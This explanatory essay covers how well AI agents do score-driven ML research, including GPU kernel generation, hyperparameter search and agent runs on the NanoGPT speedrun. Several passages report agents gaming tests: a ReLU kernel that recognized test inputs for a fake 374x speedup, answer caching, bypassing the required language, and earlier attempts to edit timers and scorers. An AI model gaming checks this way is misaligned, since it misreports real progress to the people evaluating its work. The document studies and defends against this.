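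A 2026 contest for kernels that run language models gives some further support. One entrant reported in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) that the kernels made by its fully autonomous agents were still slower than those its agents had made with human help.

Agents also run out of improvements they can find. In March 2026, a blogger set GPT-5.4 to minimize the number of processor cycles in a task from Anthropic's hiring process (*Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*). It got down to 1,347 cycles, then made no progress for about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 took over, quickly reached 1,280 and also got stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, 2026) expect this pattern in general. They compare an agent to a robot that quickly picks all the apples within its reach, so running it again achieves little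 until someone builds a taller robot.

### False speedups

A narrow set of test inputs encourages shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that GPT-5.5 had used one for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's standard test draws random inputs between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and simply returned it. The kernel passed the correctness check with a reported speedup of 374 times, but on real data it would have let every negative number through.

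The team added hidden tests that made the inputs larger, smaller or negative, and replaced the baseline. The old baseline ran PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with a faster mode for matrix multiplication turned off. A model could appear to beat PyTorch just by turning that mode on, which takes one line of code. After both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than the code they replaced. The scorer's design had accounted for the whole apparent gain. The new baseline caused most of the fall on problems that combine several operations, while the hidden tests mattered mainly for single operations. The models had five tries at each problem but couldn't test and revise their code, so 0.88 is weak evidence about agents that can.

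Agents that can test and revise their code find exploits too. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speedups of over 1,000 times on a test that let a kernel compute the answer once, store it and return the stored copy afterwards. The task in Alibaba's benchmark, from *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), is to write kernels in a particular programming language. Qwen3.7-Max scored 84.8% on correctness but used that language only 43.8% of the time, since a model could also pass the correctness check by calling existing PyTorch code.

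An exploit is usually easy to block once somebody has noticed it, and adding negative inputs takes almost no effort. But while a speedup of 374 times would make anyone suspicious, a speedup of 1.43 times might not.

### From the test to a running model

Even a genuine speedup can disappear when an engineer installs the kernel in a complete model. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team with many of the same members, had five agents rewrite the kernels of 11 models and then ran the complete models on real requests. Four of the agents produced kernels that, tested in isolation, were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as those in production use. But when the team installed whole sets of winning kernels, only 22 of 110 sets ran correctly. Some kernels conflicted with the compiler, and others crashed on input shapes that the isolated test had not included. One set passed every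 kernel check but made an image generator produce only textures.

After the team removed the faulty kernels, the agents' overall speedups ranged from 0.96 to 1.25, and language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. The isolated test also ranked the agents wrongly. In that test, Claude Code matched or beat KDA, a harness that adds planning and review to the same Claude model. On complete models, KDA scored three times as high as Claude Code, mostly because all 11 of its models worked and only 6 of Claude Code's did.

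Testing on complete models is also automatic, so it can measure much of what the isolated score misses, though each attempt takes more compute. Agents can optimize against the isolated test and run the full-model test only on the best candidates. The *LLM4LLM* (2026) system already accepts a kernel only after testing its accuracy and speed inside the real model.

People still have to make some decisions, starting with which kernel to optimize. For today's model, they can choose using a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. But if researchers are about to change the model's design, nobody can measure how much the same kernel will matter in the next one.

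Someone also has to choose which matrix shapes to tune and test a kernel on. AlphaEvolve's engineers collected shapes that Google's own staff had used and held back half of them to test the result. This is harder when shapes vary more. Meta's recommendation models each use thousands of matrix shapes, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), so tuning for every one is impractical. Meta instead uses a formula to predict which existing kernel will be fastest for a given shape.

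The right precision depends on what the rest of the model can tolerate, as the TriMul organizers' warning shows. Memory involves a similar tradeoff. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels on KernelBench, 28% needed more memory than the PyTorch version, which the usual score doesn't measure. A lab could add a penalty for memory, but somebody would have to decide how much extra memory to accept for each millisecond saved.

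The score also leaves out the work of maintaining a kernel. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) timed TTT-Discover's unchanged TriMul kernel with three versions of Triton, the language it is written in, and got 1,262, 1,229 and 1,164 microseconds. Changing the Triton version can therefore change a kernel's time by 8%, which is more than Chen and colleagues' margin over cuDNN. The speed of competing software also changes, typically by 1% to 9% in four months for the production software in *FastKernels*. Agents may make maintenance much easier, though. Chen and colleagues' agent needed only about 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to another common form of attention.

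### Grid, random and model-based search

Hyperparameter tuning has no reference output to match, and every attempt requires a training run. Tuning methods differ in how they choose which settings to try next.

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Autoresearch's training file has 14. Trying three values of each would take $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, runs. At five minutes per run, that would take about 45 years on one chip.

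Random search draws each hyperparameter's value at random from a range. If 5% of the combinations in those ranges are good, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ draws is $1 - 0.95^n$, which passes 95% at 59 draws regardless of the number of hyperparameters. Random search also wastes fewer runs on hyperparameters that don't matter. If only the learning rate matters, nine random runs test nine values of it, compared with three for nine runs on a three-by-three grid.

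Model-based methods, such as TPE and CMA-ES, use the results so far to choose the next run. TPE divides past runs into good and bad, estimates how the settings in each group are distributed, and proposes settings more typical of the good group than the bad. CMA-ES samples settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the samples that scored best.

All these methods need someone to list the hyperparameters and set a range for each. If the best learning rate lies outside the chosen range, none of them will test it.

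### Architecture search after 2017

In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google extended automated search to the design of the network itself. One network proposed 12,800 designs for image classifiers, 800 graphics processors trained them, and the accuracy of each served as the reward for the first network. But Zoph and Le had specified the options it could choose from. For each layer, it picked from a few filter sizes and a few numbers of filters, and selected which earlier layers to connect.

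Two years later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that random search did about as well as a leading architecture-search method on two standard benchmarks. This suggests much of the credit belonged to the people who designed the search spaces, since nearly any architecture drawn from a good space does fairly well.

Automated search took over a lot of routine tuning and sometimes found new components. In 2021 a Google team's search for a better transformer found that squaring the output of ReLU helped, and nanochat now does this. But that search started from an existing transformer. People designed the transformer in 2017, and no search over layers of image filters could have produced it.

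### Can agents rewrite the search space?

Karpathy told his critics that an agent that edits code doesn't need a preset list of options. One of those critics had asked for a comparison with standard tuning programs, and Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each method 24 hours of five-minute training runs and repeated this three times. Some methods could change only the 14 hyperparameters, within ranges the team had set by hand, while others could rewrite any of the training code. The starting loss was about 0.991 bits per byte.

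| Method | What it could change | Average best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 |
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 |

Random search achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement, largely because 56% of its runs needed more memory than the chip had. TPE learned to avoid such settings, and only 11% of its runs failed that way. Random search still beat the Qwen agent that could change only the 14 hyperparameters. That agent made small adjustments around its starting point.

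Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it. That seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6. Its average was 0.0002 behind TPE's, about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs of either method, so the two effectively tied. On this task, being able to rewrite everything gave the agent no measurable advantage over a program that adjusted 14 numbers, but the agent did as well as TPE without anyone having to choose those numbers or their ranges. The agents had no tools and could not look up papers, and the experiment dates from March 2026, so current agents would probably do better.

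The combined method did best. CMA-ES proposed most of the settings, but on 30% of the runs its proposal and current estimates went to the language model, which could change the proposal. In one run, the model changed the proposed batch size from 61 to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware, and switched every layer to a form of attention that needs less compute. The loss reached a new low. The model contributed information about transformers that CMA-ES would have had to find by trial and error, while CMA-ES kept better track of which settings had already worked.

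So agents loosen the old limit, but they still search inside boundaries a person has set. In autoresearch these are the dataset, the five-minute training time and the scorer. The agent couldn't safely control the scorer too, because a lower score might then only mean an easier test. Within those boundaries, people can still widen the search. Karpathy did so with one instruction, which pointed his agent to another project for ideas. An older tuning program would have needed someone to turn each idea into code and give it a range.

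## Where did the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun come from?

Modded-nanogpt, the project that Karpathy pointed his agent to, hosts the NanoGPT speedrun. Since May 2024 its contributors have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they publish the code behind each record. These records are probably the best public history of training research driven by a score. In a January 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy said that many of nanochat's latest improvements had come from modded-nanogpt.

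### The rules

Entrants race to train a model on eight H100 chips to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 1 in 27. The main version of the contest starts from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, while nanochat's speedrun aims at the largest. Karpathy's reproduction of the small model reached 3.28 in 45 minutes, which became the time to beat.

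*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets entrants change nearly everything, but not the streams of training and validation tokens. Entrants must also submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss meets the target. In January 2025 the rule about tokens excluded a 2.77-minute run that would have been a record. Its speed came from a better tokenizer that nearly halved the vocabulary.

After the 21st record, Jordan added a rule banning a compiler setting that contributors had been using. The setting saved about 3 seconds of training but took about 25 minutes of preparation, which the measured time didn't include. When he timed the record again under the new rule, the time rose from 2.93 minutes to 3.00.

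Times also vary between machines, so an entrant reruns the old record on the same machine as the new code, and the maintainer subtracts the difference from the official time. In one case the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code 86.22, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds, from 86.10 to 85.58.

At $3 an hour per chip, the 45-minute run cost $18. Every record made the next experiment a little cheaper, and by March 2026 a record run cost less than 60 cents, excluding the few minutes of compilation before it.

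### How METR classified the records

In April 2026, METR published a classification of the first 77 records. The 36 contributors who set them had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. One researcher, with help from Claude Code, reviewed the code changes behind each record and rated them on depth (how non-obvious the idea was) and provenance (where it came from).

| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example |
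|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | Simple use of a library, or hyperparameter tuning | Upgrading PyTorch |
| Depth | Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases |
| Depth | Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious one from another field | Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model learned information about pairs of neighboring tokens |
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |
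| Provenance | Imported | Direct use of a published technique or library | FlashAttention-3 |
| Provenance | Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Shortcuts between early and late layers, from an image network called U-net |
| Provenance | Invented | The core idea began in the speedrun | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention |

On a logarithmic scale, as with nanochat's gains, a group of changes that made training $f$ times faster accounts for $\ln f / \ln 31$ of the total. Counting minutes saved would understate the later gains, because the early records had more minutes to save. The records after the 20th doubled the speed but would make up less than 4% of the total.

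| Group | Speedup | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow and moderate | 21 times | 89% |
| Deep and breakthrough | about 1.5 times | 11% |
| Imported | 6.7 times | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 times | 14% |

(The last three shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

### Borrowed ideas and inventions

The 89% figure gives some support to people who expect metrics to drive most research. Most of the speedup came from changes that a competent engineer might have tried, and timing the runs showed which ones helped. Record 7 was a PyTorch upgrade that cut training time by 8%. Record 12 switched to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for writing attention code, and cut training time by 30%, more than Muon did when it was introduced.

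Contributors didn't always need to know why a change worked. The model contains several dozen adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an essay from October 2025, reports that training ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of these numbers than with 64. Its author suspects that this has to do with how the chips read memory, but isn't sure. The change went in anyway and saved about 1.5 seconds.

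The 55% of the gains that came from imported ideas supports the view that an automatic metric drives less of the research. A contributor can import an idea quickly because somebody else has already done the research. METR notes that FlexAttention is a sophisticated library but that switching to it was fairly simple. Contributors could confirm that it helped by timing a run, but only after people at PyTorch had built it.

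Inventions also became more common. The first 20 records, up to January 2025, mostly brought the code up to date with published research. They made training 15 times faster, which is 79% of the whole gain, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the next 57 records were inventions.

Muon's first record accounts for about half of the 1.6-fold gain from inventions. The later inventions made up about a third of the records since January 2025 and together made training roughly 1.27 times faster, which is about a third of the gain in that period. Frontier labs probably resemble this later period more than the earlier one, because their researchers have already adopted most of the published techniques that are easy to use.

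But at least one of the imported ideas came from scored research. The squared ReLU, an early borrowing, came from Google's automated search. The 55% therefore shows how much the contestants borrowed, but not how much of the original research relied on judgment.

The shares also depend on some debatable labels, since someone else might draw the line between an adaptation and an invention differently. Many records combine several changes, such as Record 5, which changed the embeddings, activation function, starting weights and attention layers. The classification may underrate recent inventions, because a breakthrough has to be widely adopted, which takes time. The history contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often shallow or deep ideas fail.

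### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at a time.

An update to a weight matrix is a combination of directions, each with its own strength. A few directions are often much stronger than the others, so most of the learning happens along those few. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal. If the update is $G = USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths, Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$.

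Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down so that no strength is above 1, then applies a formula to it five times. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Each time, it changes a strength $s$ to

$$3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5.$$

If one direction has a strength of 0.8 and another has 0.1, five rounds bring them to about 1.12 and 0.71, so the first goes from eight times as strong as the second to only 1.6 times as strong. More rounds would not bring both to exactly 1, because Jordan chose the numbers in the formula to raise small strengths quickly. He found that the remaining differences hardly matter.

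Muon came out of both theory and hill-climbing. Jordan tried this kind of repeated formula because Jeremy Bernstein sent him a draft of a theoretical paper, written with Laker Newhouse, that suggested it for an existing optimizer called Shampoo. Jordan worked out many of the details by experiment, including the form of the formula, the low-precision arithmetic and the order of the steps. He did this in an earlier speedrun for training image classifiers, where a score was enough to choose between versions of Muon.

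In October 2024, the Muon optimizer cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Jordan estimates that in this contest a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same data as one trained with Adam, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. Developers of much larger models later adopted it, including Moonshot AI for Kimi K2 and Z.ai for GLM-4.5. Work driven by a cheap automatic metric can therefore produce a tool that matters well beyond the contest, though Muon is the best example among 77 records, not a typical one.

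The origin of a gain can also be hard to classify. Other researchers developed Polar Express, a more accurate way to equalize the strengths, and tested it on Muon. Contributors then brought it into the speedrun. Strictly speaking, Polar Express was an import, but part of the research behind it was a response to Muon, which came out of the speedrun.

### What a 1% gain costs

In July 2026, METR estimated that each 1% cut in the record training time since January 2025 had taken about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

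The estimate starts from interviews with two contributors who together had submitted 25 of the 82 records by then. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that cut training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58.

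Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. Record 34 took 25 hours of work, and about 20 of those went into exploring, mostly without success. The contributor who invented Paired Head Attention tried around 30 ideas over three days, and this was the one that worked, cutting training time by 3.1%. Record 43 took only five hours because the contributor used an existing paper and changed one line of code, which cut training time by 1.3%.

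One of the two said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both had done most of their experiments on a single chip. One had spent about $3,000 on compute for 18 records, or roughly $170 per record. The six records in the interviews took an average of 24 hours of the researcher's time, worth about $3,600 at METR's rate. The balance between compute and labor costs may be very different at a frontier lab, where testing an idea on a large model can cost far more than the researcher's time.

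When an automatic score makes ideas easy to test, people don't have to predict which ones will work. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by someone who used to put a lot of effort into such predictions, but now only checks that an idea is plausible before testing it. The essay recommends having 20 bad ideas and learning from them on the way to a good one. Its writer doesn't work in AI and had been looking at language models for only six months, in their free time, yet came up with most of the changes it describes. Constant feedback from timed runs partly made up for having no colleagues in the field.

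But contributors needed more than run times to come up with ideas. The same author noticed that the model perfectly predicted an odd web address, stickygooeycreamychewy.com, the second time it appeared in a text. Working out how the model did this led to a change in the attention windows, which limit how much earlier text each layer can use. Nobody would have noticed that address from the average loss. One of METR's interviewees similarly looked through the data and the model's weights for anomalies, while the other got ideas from papers.

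The real cost per 1% is probably higher than $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one interviewee spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, those hours would add 28 to each, more than the direct work on an average record. The correction of 1.58 is also uncertain because it relies on six records. METR's 95% interval for it runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would imply 11 to 26 hours of work per 1%.

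According to METR, inventions took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as imports. Part of this difference may come from the instructions to Claude, which warned that ideas classified as inventions had probably taken substantial time. The hours for imports also don't include the work that went into the original research.

Even so, borrowing was cheaper for the contestants. METR estimates that the 82 records cost about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, in total. The first 19 records cost around $50,000 of that and account for about three quarters of the gain. After that, the cost of each further 1% gain stayed steady while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR had expected the cost to rise as the easier ideas ran out, and doubts that it would stay flat over a wider range.

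### Four records credited to agents

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent along with a person. All four agents were specialized systems that companies built for this kind of research. The savings below come from the list of record times in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Record | Agent | Main changes | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Communication between chips; shortcuts between layers | 1.2% |
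| 60 | Locus | A fused kernel for calculating the loss | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | Better use of memory in kernels | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate; shorter texts early in training | 1.3% |

Station also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months without anyone noticing.

Together the four records cut training time by 3.8%. They make up 7% of the records set since the 20th and about 5% of the gain, so they were only slightly smaller than average. METR rated all of them shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. That is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because even if agents invented things as often as the later contestants did, four records would have about a one-in-five chance of including no inventions.

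It is also unclear how much credit the agents deserve, because the companies didn't disclose how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work. Later experiments provide far more attempts to examine, including 153 autonomous runs in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

### A sixfold speedup in October 2026

From early 2025 to April 2026, no single record cut training time by more than about 8%. Then one record combined several changes and cut the time by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026 Brunborg reduced it to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional gain than all the other records since the start of 2025 put together.

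Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training. They build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text that records which tokens follow each short sequence. When the model reaches a sequence in the table, it receives the most common next tokens as hints, and it learns how much weight to give them. Most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes, but the hints also help with rarer text. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens. On these passages, Brunborg's model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

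At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%, a speedup of this size would have cost about $440,000 in labor, more than all 82 earlier records. METR's steady rate was therefore a poor guide to how much one idea could speed up training.

The speedup makes up about 30% of the whole gain since May 2024. If it counts as an invention, inventions account for at least 38% of that gain, compared with 14% in METR's period. But it could also count as an adaptation, since tables of word sequences are an old technique in language modeling.

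It is less clear how much we can learn about training research in general from the sixfold speedup. Much of the improvement comes from looking up text that the model would otherwise have had to learn, and the contest's score doesn't distinguish looking up from learning. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calls the speedrun a fascinating "model organism" for studying better training methods, but warns that it suffers from benchmark hacking and can't capture effects that depend on scale.

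## How far do AI agents get when they can see the score?

In 2024, AI agents outscored human experts when time was short but fell behind when both had longer. RE-Bench, a benchmark that METR published that year, tested agents and experts on the same seven research-engineering tasks, each with a score they could check while working. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

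The best agents of 2026 can keep finding improvements for more than a week. But they rely almost entirely on methods that people have already published, and they gain much less when they start from code that people have spent two years optimizing.

### 153 runs on one speedrun

The largest public test so far is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026. The company, which trains models and builds tools for research agents, did 153 runs with 18 models. The task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants must still reach a validation loss of 3.28, but they can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights.

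Each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agent started from a tuned script that needed 3,290 steps and was told to keep lowering that number and never stop to ask for help. The best human entry, still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600 steps. The agents knew a better method existed but had to find it themselves.

To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, which left roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect set these strict rules because agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Another AI model checked every run for cheating once an hour. It found none in hundreds of reports, so the team stopped using it.

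These are some of the results:

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |
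| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 |

(The gap is the 690 steps between the starting script and the best human entry.)

Fable 5 saved 564 steps, about half on the first day and the rest over the following week. The run took about 1,670 chip-hours, which would cost around $5,000 at $3 an hour, not counting the use of the model itself.

The final results exaggerate Fable 5's lead over Opus 5, because Fable 5's run lasted three times as long. After one day, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead, which is less than the typical 54-step difference between two runs of the same model at that point. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is much too large to be luck. The table also shows each model close to its best, since the team usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs at equal numbers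 of experiments or equal amounts of text written, so they weren't ahead just because they tried more things.

### Why similar ideas gave different results

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, including better scaling of the optimizer's updates, limits on the size of the weights, a learning rate that stays high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The models differed mainly in how they tested these ideas and what they concluded from the results.

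Training runs in an earlier Prime Intellect study took about ten minutes each on a machine like this one. At that rate, an agent can test about 140 ideas a day once each, or only 17 if it runs each one eight times. A single run is unreliable because the loss varies from seed to seed. The pass mark implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013, and a useful change can improve the loss by less than that.

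The estimate of this noise in the instructions was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs are concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because the chips' calculations aren't perfectly repeatable.

That discovery lets agents compare recipes with fewer runs. Suppose a run's loss is $r + s + h$, where $r$ depends on the recipe, $s$ on the seed and $h$ on the hardware. If an agent tests two recipes with different seeds, the difference between their losses has a noise variance of $2(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_h^2)$. If it uses the same seed for both, $s$ cancels out and the variance falls to $2\sigma_h^2$. If the standard deviation of the hardware noise is a fifth that of the seed noise, one pair of runs on a shared seed would be as informative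 as 26 pairs on different seeds. The real benefit is smaller, because a seed that suits one recipe may not suit another, but several agents redesigned their testing around shared seeds.

Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds, and used all eight seeds only when they judged it worthwhile based on their estimate of the noise.

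The stronger models also returned to old results. Opus 5 retuned a setting it had already tested under an older recipe and got a new record. Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. A late retest saved Fable 5 another 31 steps.

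Some agents worked out why an idea had failed before giving up on it. One Kimi K3 agent tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for its version of Muon. It then built a tiny test problem and found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they barely reduced the error. The agent fixed at least one bug, which lowered the loss to 3.57, but it still rejected SOAP.

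Another Kimi K3 agent looked for better coefficients for the formula that Muon uses to equalize the strengths of its updates. In exact arithmetic, the new coefficients brought every strength to within 0.1% of 1, while the standard ones left them between 0.68 and 1.13. But when the agent trained a model with the new coefficients, the loss was 0.002 higher than with the standard ones. That difference is not much more than noise, which is consistent with Jordan's finding that the remaining differences in strength hardly matter.

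These habits are a form of research judgment, because even with a score, the agents had to decide which results to believe and which experiment to run next. Judgment, as well as persistence, can therefore help an agent do better on an automatic metric. It isn't clear how much of the gap these habits explain, since Prime Intellect didn't give weaker models a harness that forced them to repeat borderline tests. If such a harness closed much of the gap, engineers could make up for some of the missing judgment by building rules into the harness.

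### Borrowed ideas again

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, because the models clearly understood the optimizers they were changing. The company can't tell whether the limit comes from the models or the setup. The setup may be partly responsible, because an agent told to keep beating its current best has a reason to prefer small, safe gains.

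Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) had tested for novelty more directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, when the best human entry was at 2,990. But the agents could read other people's submissions, and their records depended on those submissions. Both final recipes used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that came from a human contributor. Opus 4.7 found it only after a restart, when it looked at the contest's submissions again.

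In one phase of the study, every idea had to pass a novelty check before an agent could test it. The agents wrote up many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

Opus 4.7 also tended to stop too early. Its instructions said to continue without help, but in its first session it repeatedly declared itself finished and waited for a person, leaving about 22 hours idle. At one point it called itself "exhausted". Its best result in that session was 3,100 steps before it exchanged ideas with the other agent, and it later saved another 170 with new ideas from people. GPT-5.5 almost never stopped, but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. People intervened around 100 times in total, mostly to check what an agent was doing.

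GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May with access to the human submissions, but only to 3,234 in August without the internet. The gap gives some idea of how much the submissions helped, but it can't all be due to borrowing, because the August run lasted only about a day and had no people to redirect it. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps without internet access, which beat everything in the May study. It may have learned some of the relevant methods from its training data, though, since the models' knowledge ends at different dates.

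Two other benchmarks use the history of the speedrun. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, gives agents about 2.7 days on one machine without internet access. According to Prime Intellect, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. That is about what GPT-5.5 managed in August, and far below Fable 5's result. But the tasks differ, and matching five months of progress on a contest is harder than closing a gap that known optimizer methods can mostly close.

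### The expenditure horizon

A lab choosing between agents and people also needs to know what each improvement costs. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

Let $a(x)$ be the percentage by which an agent cuts training time after spending $x$ dollars, and let $c$ be what a 1% cut costs when a person does the work. The horizon is the budget $X$ at which

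$$a(X) = \frac{X}{c}.$$

METR set $c$ at $2,500, its estimate for recent NanoGPT records. An agent might cut training time by 1% with its first $500 and then find nothing else. A person would cut it by only 0.2% with $500 and would need $2,500 to match the agent, so the agent's horizon is $2,500. Spending that much on the agent would still be a mistake, because the last $2,000 would bring no further improvement.

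The measure depends on agents running out of improvements sooner than people do, as they did on RE-Bench. An agent that never fell behind people would have no horizon. METR says that agents that never fell behind across frontier AI research would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D.

METR ran six models on the main speedrun. The models started from record 78, set in March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000 for the model and its experiments combined. The agents had continuous access to 32 H100 chips.

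Before the runs, METR blocked several ways of cheating that agents had tried in earlier versions. It moved the timer and the scorer into files that the agents couldn't edit, and it checked that the model was untrained when the clock started. It also discarded an earlier set of runs that started from record 12. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 had openly applied "known speedrun improvements" because it remembered later records from its training data. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after the 78th.

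The agents' own scores overstated their progress because some of the gains were luck, so METR re-timed every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR considers this equivalent to one or two human contributions.

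The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed what the two best agents had done. These were the largest changes, with gains estimated before METR repeated the timings:

| Agent | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer steps, with a larger share for the final stage on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Merge; good optimization |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention window in the final stage | 0.6% | Merge, but less general |
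| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject; brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Merge; good optimization |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject; brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load training data more efficiently | 0.4% | Merge; good optimization |

The maintainer would have merged about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected ideas were too specific to this contest's target, a loss of 3.28. For example, stopping updates late in training is a reasonable technique, but GPT-5.5 stopped them when the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28, a rule that would be useless to anyone with a different goal.

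Of the agents' work, the maintainer liked GPT-5.5's new data loader best. GPT-5.5 found it by measuring how long each part of a training step took, as a human engineer might. But most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less likely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly different combinations of the same few settings.

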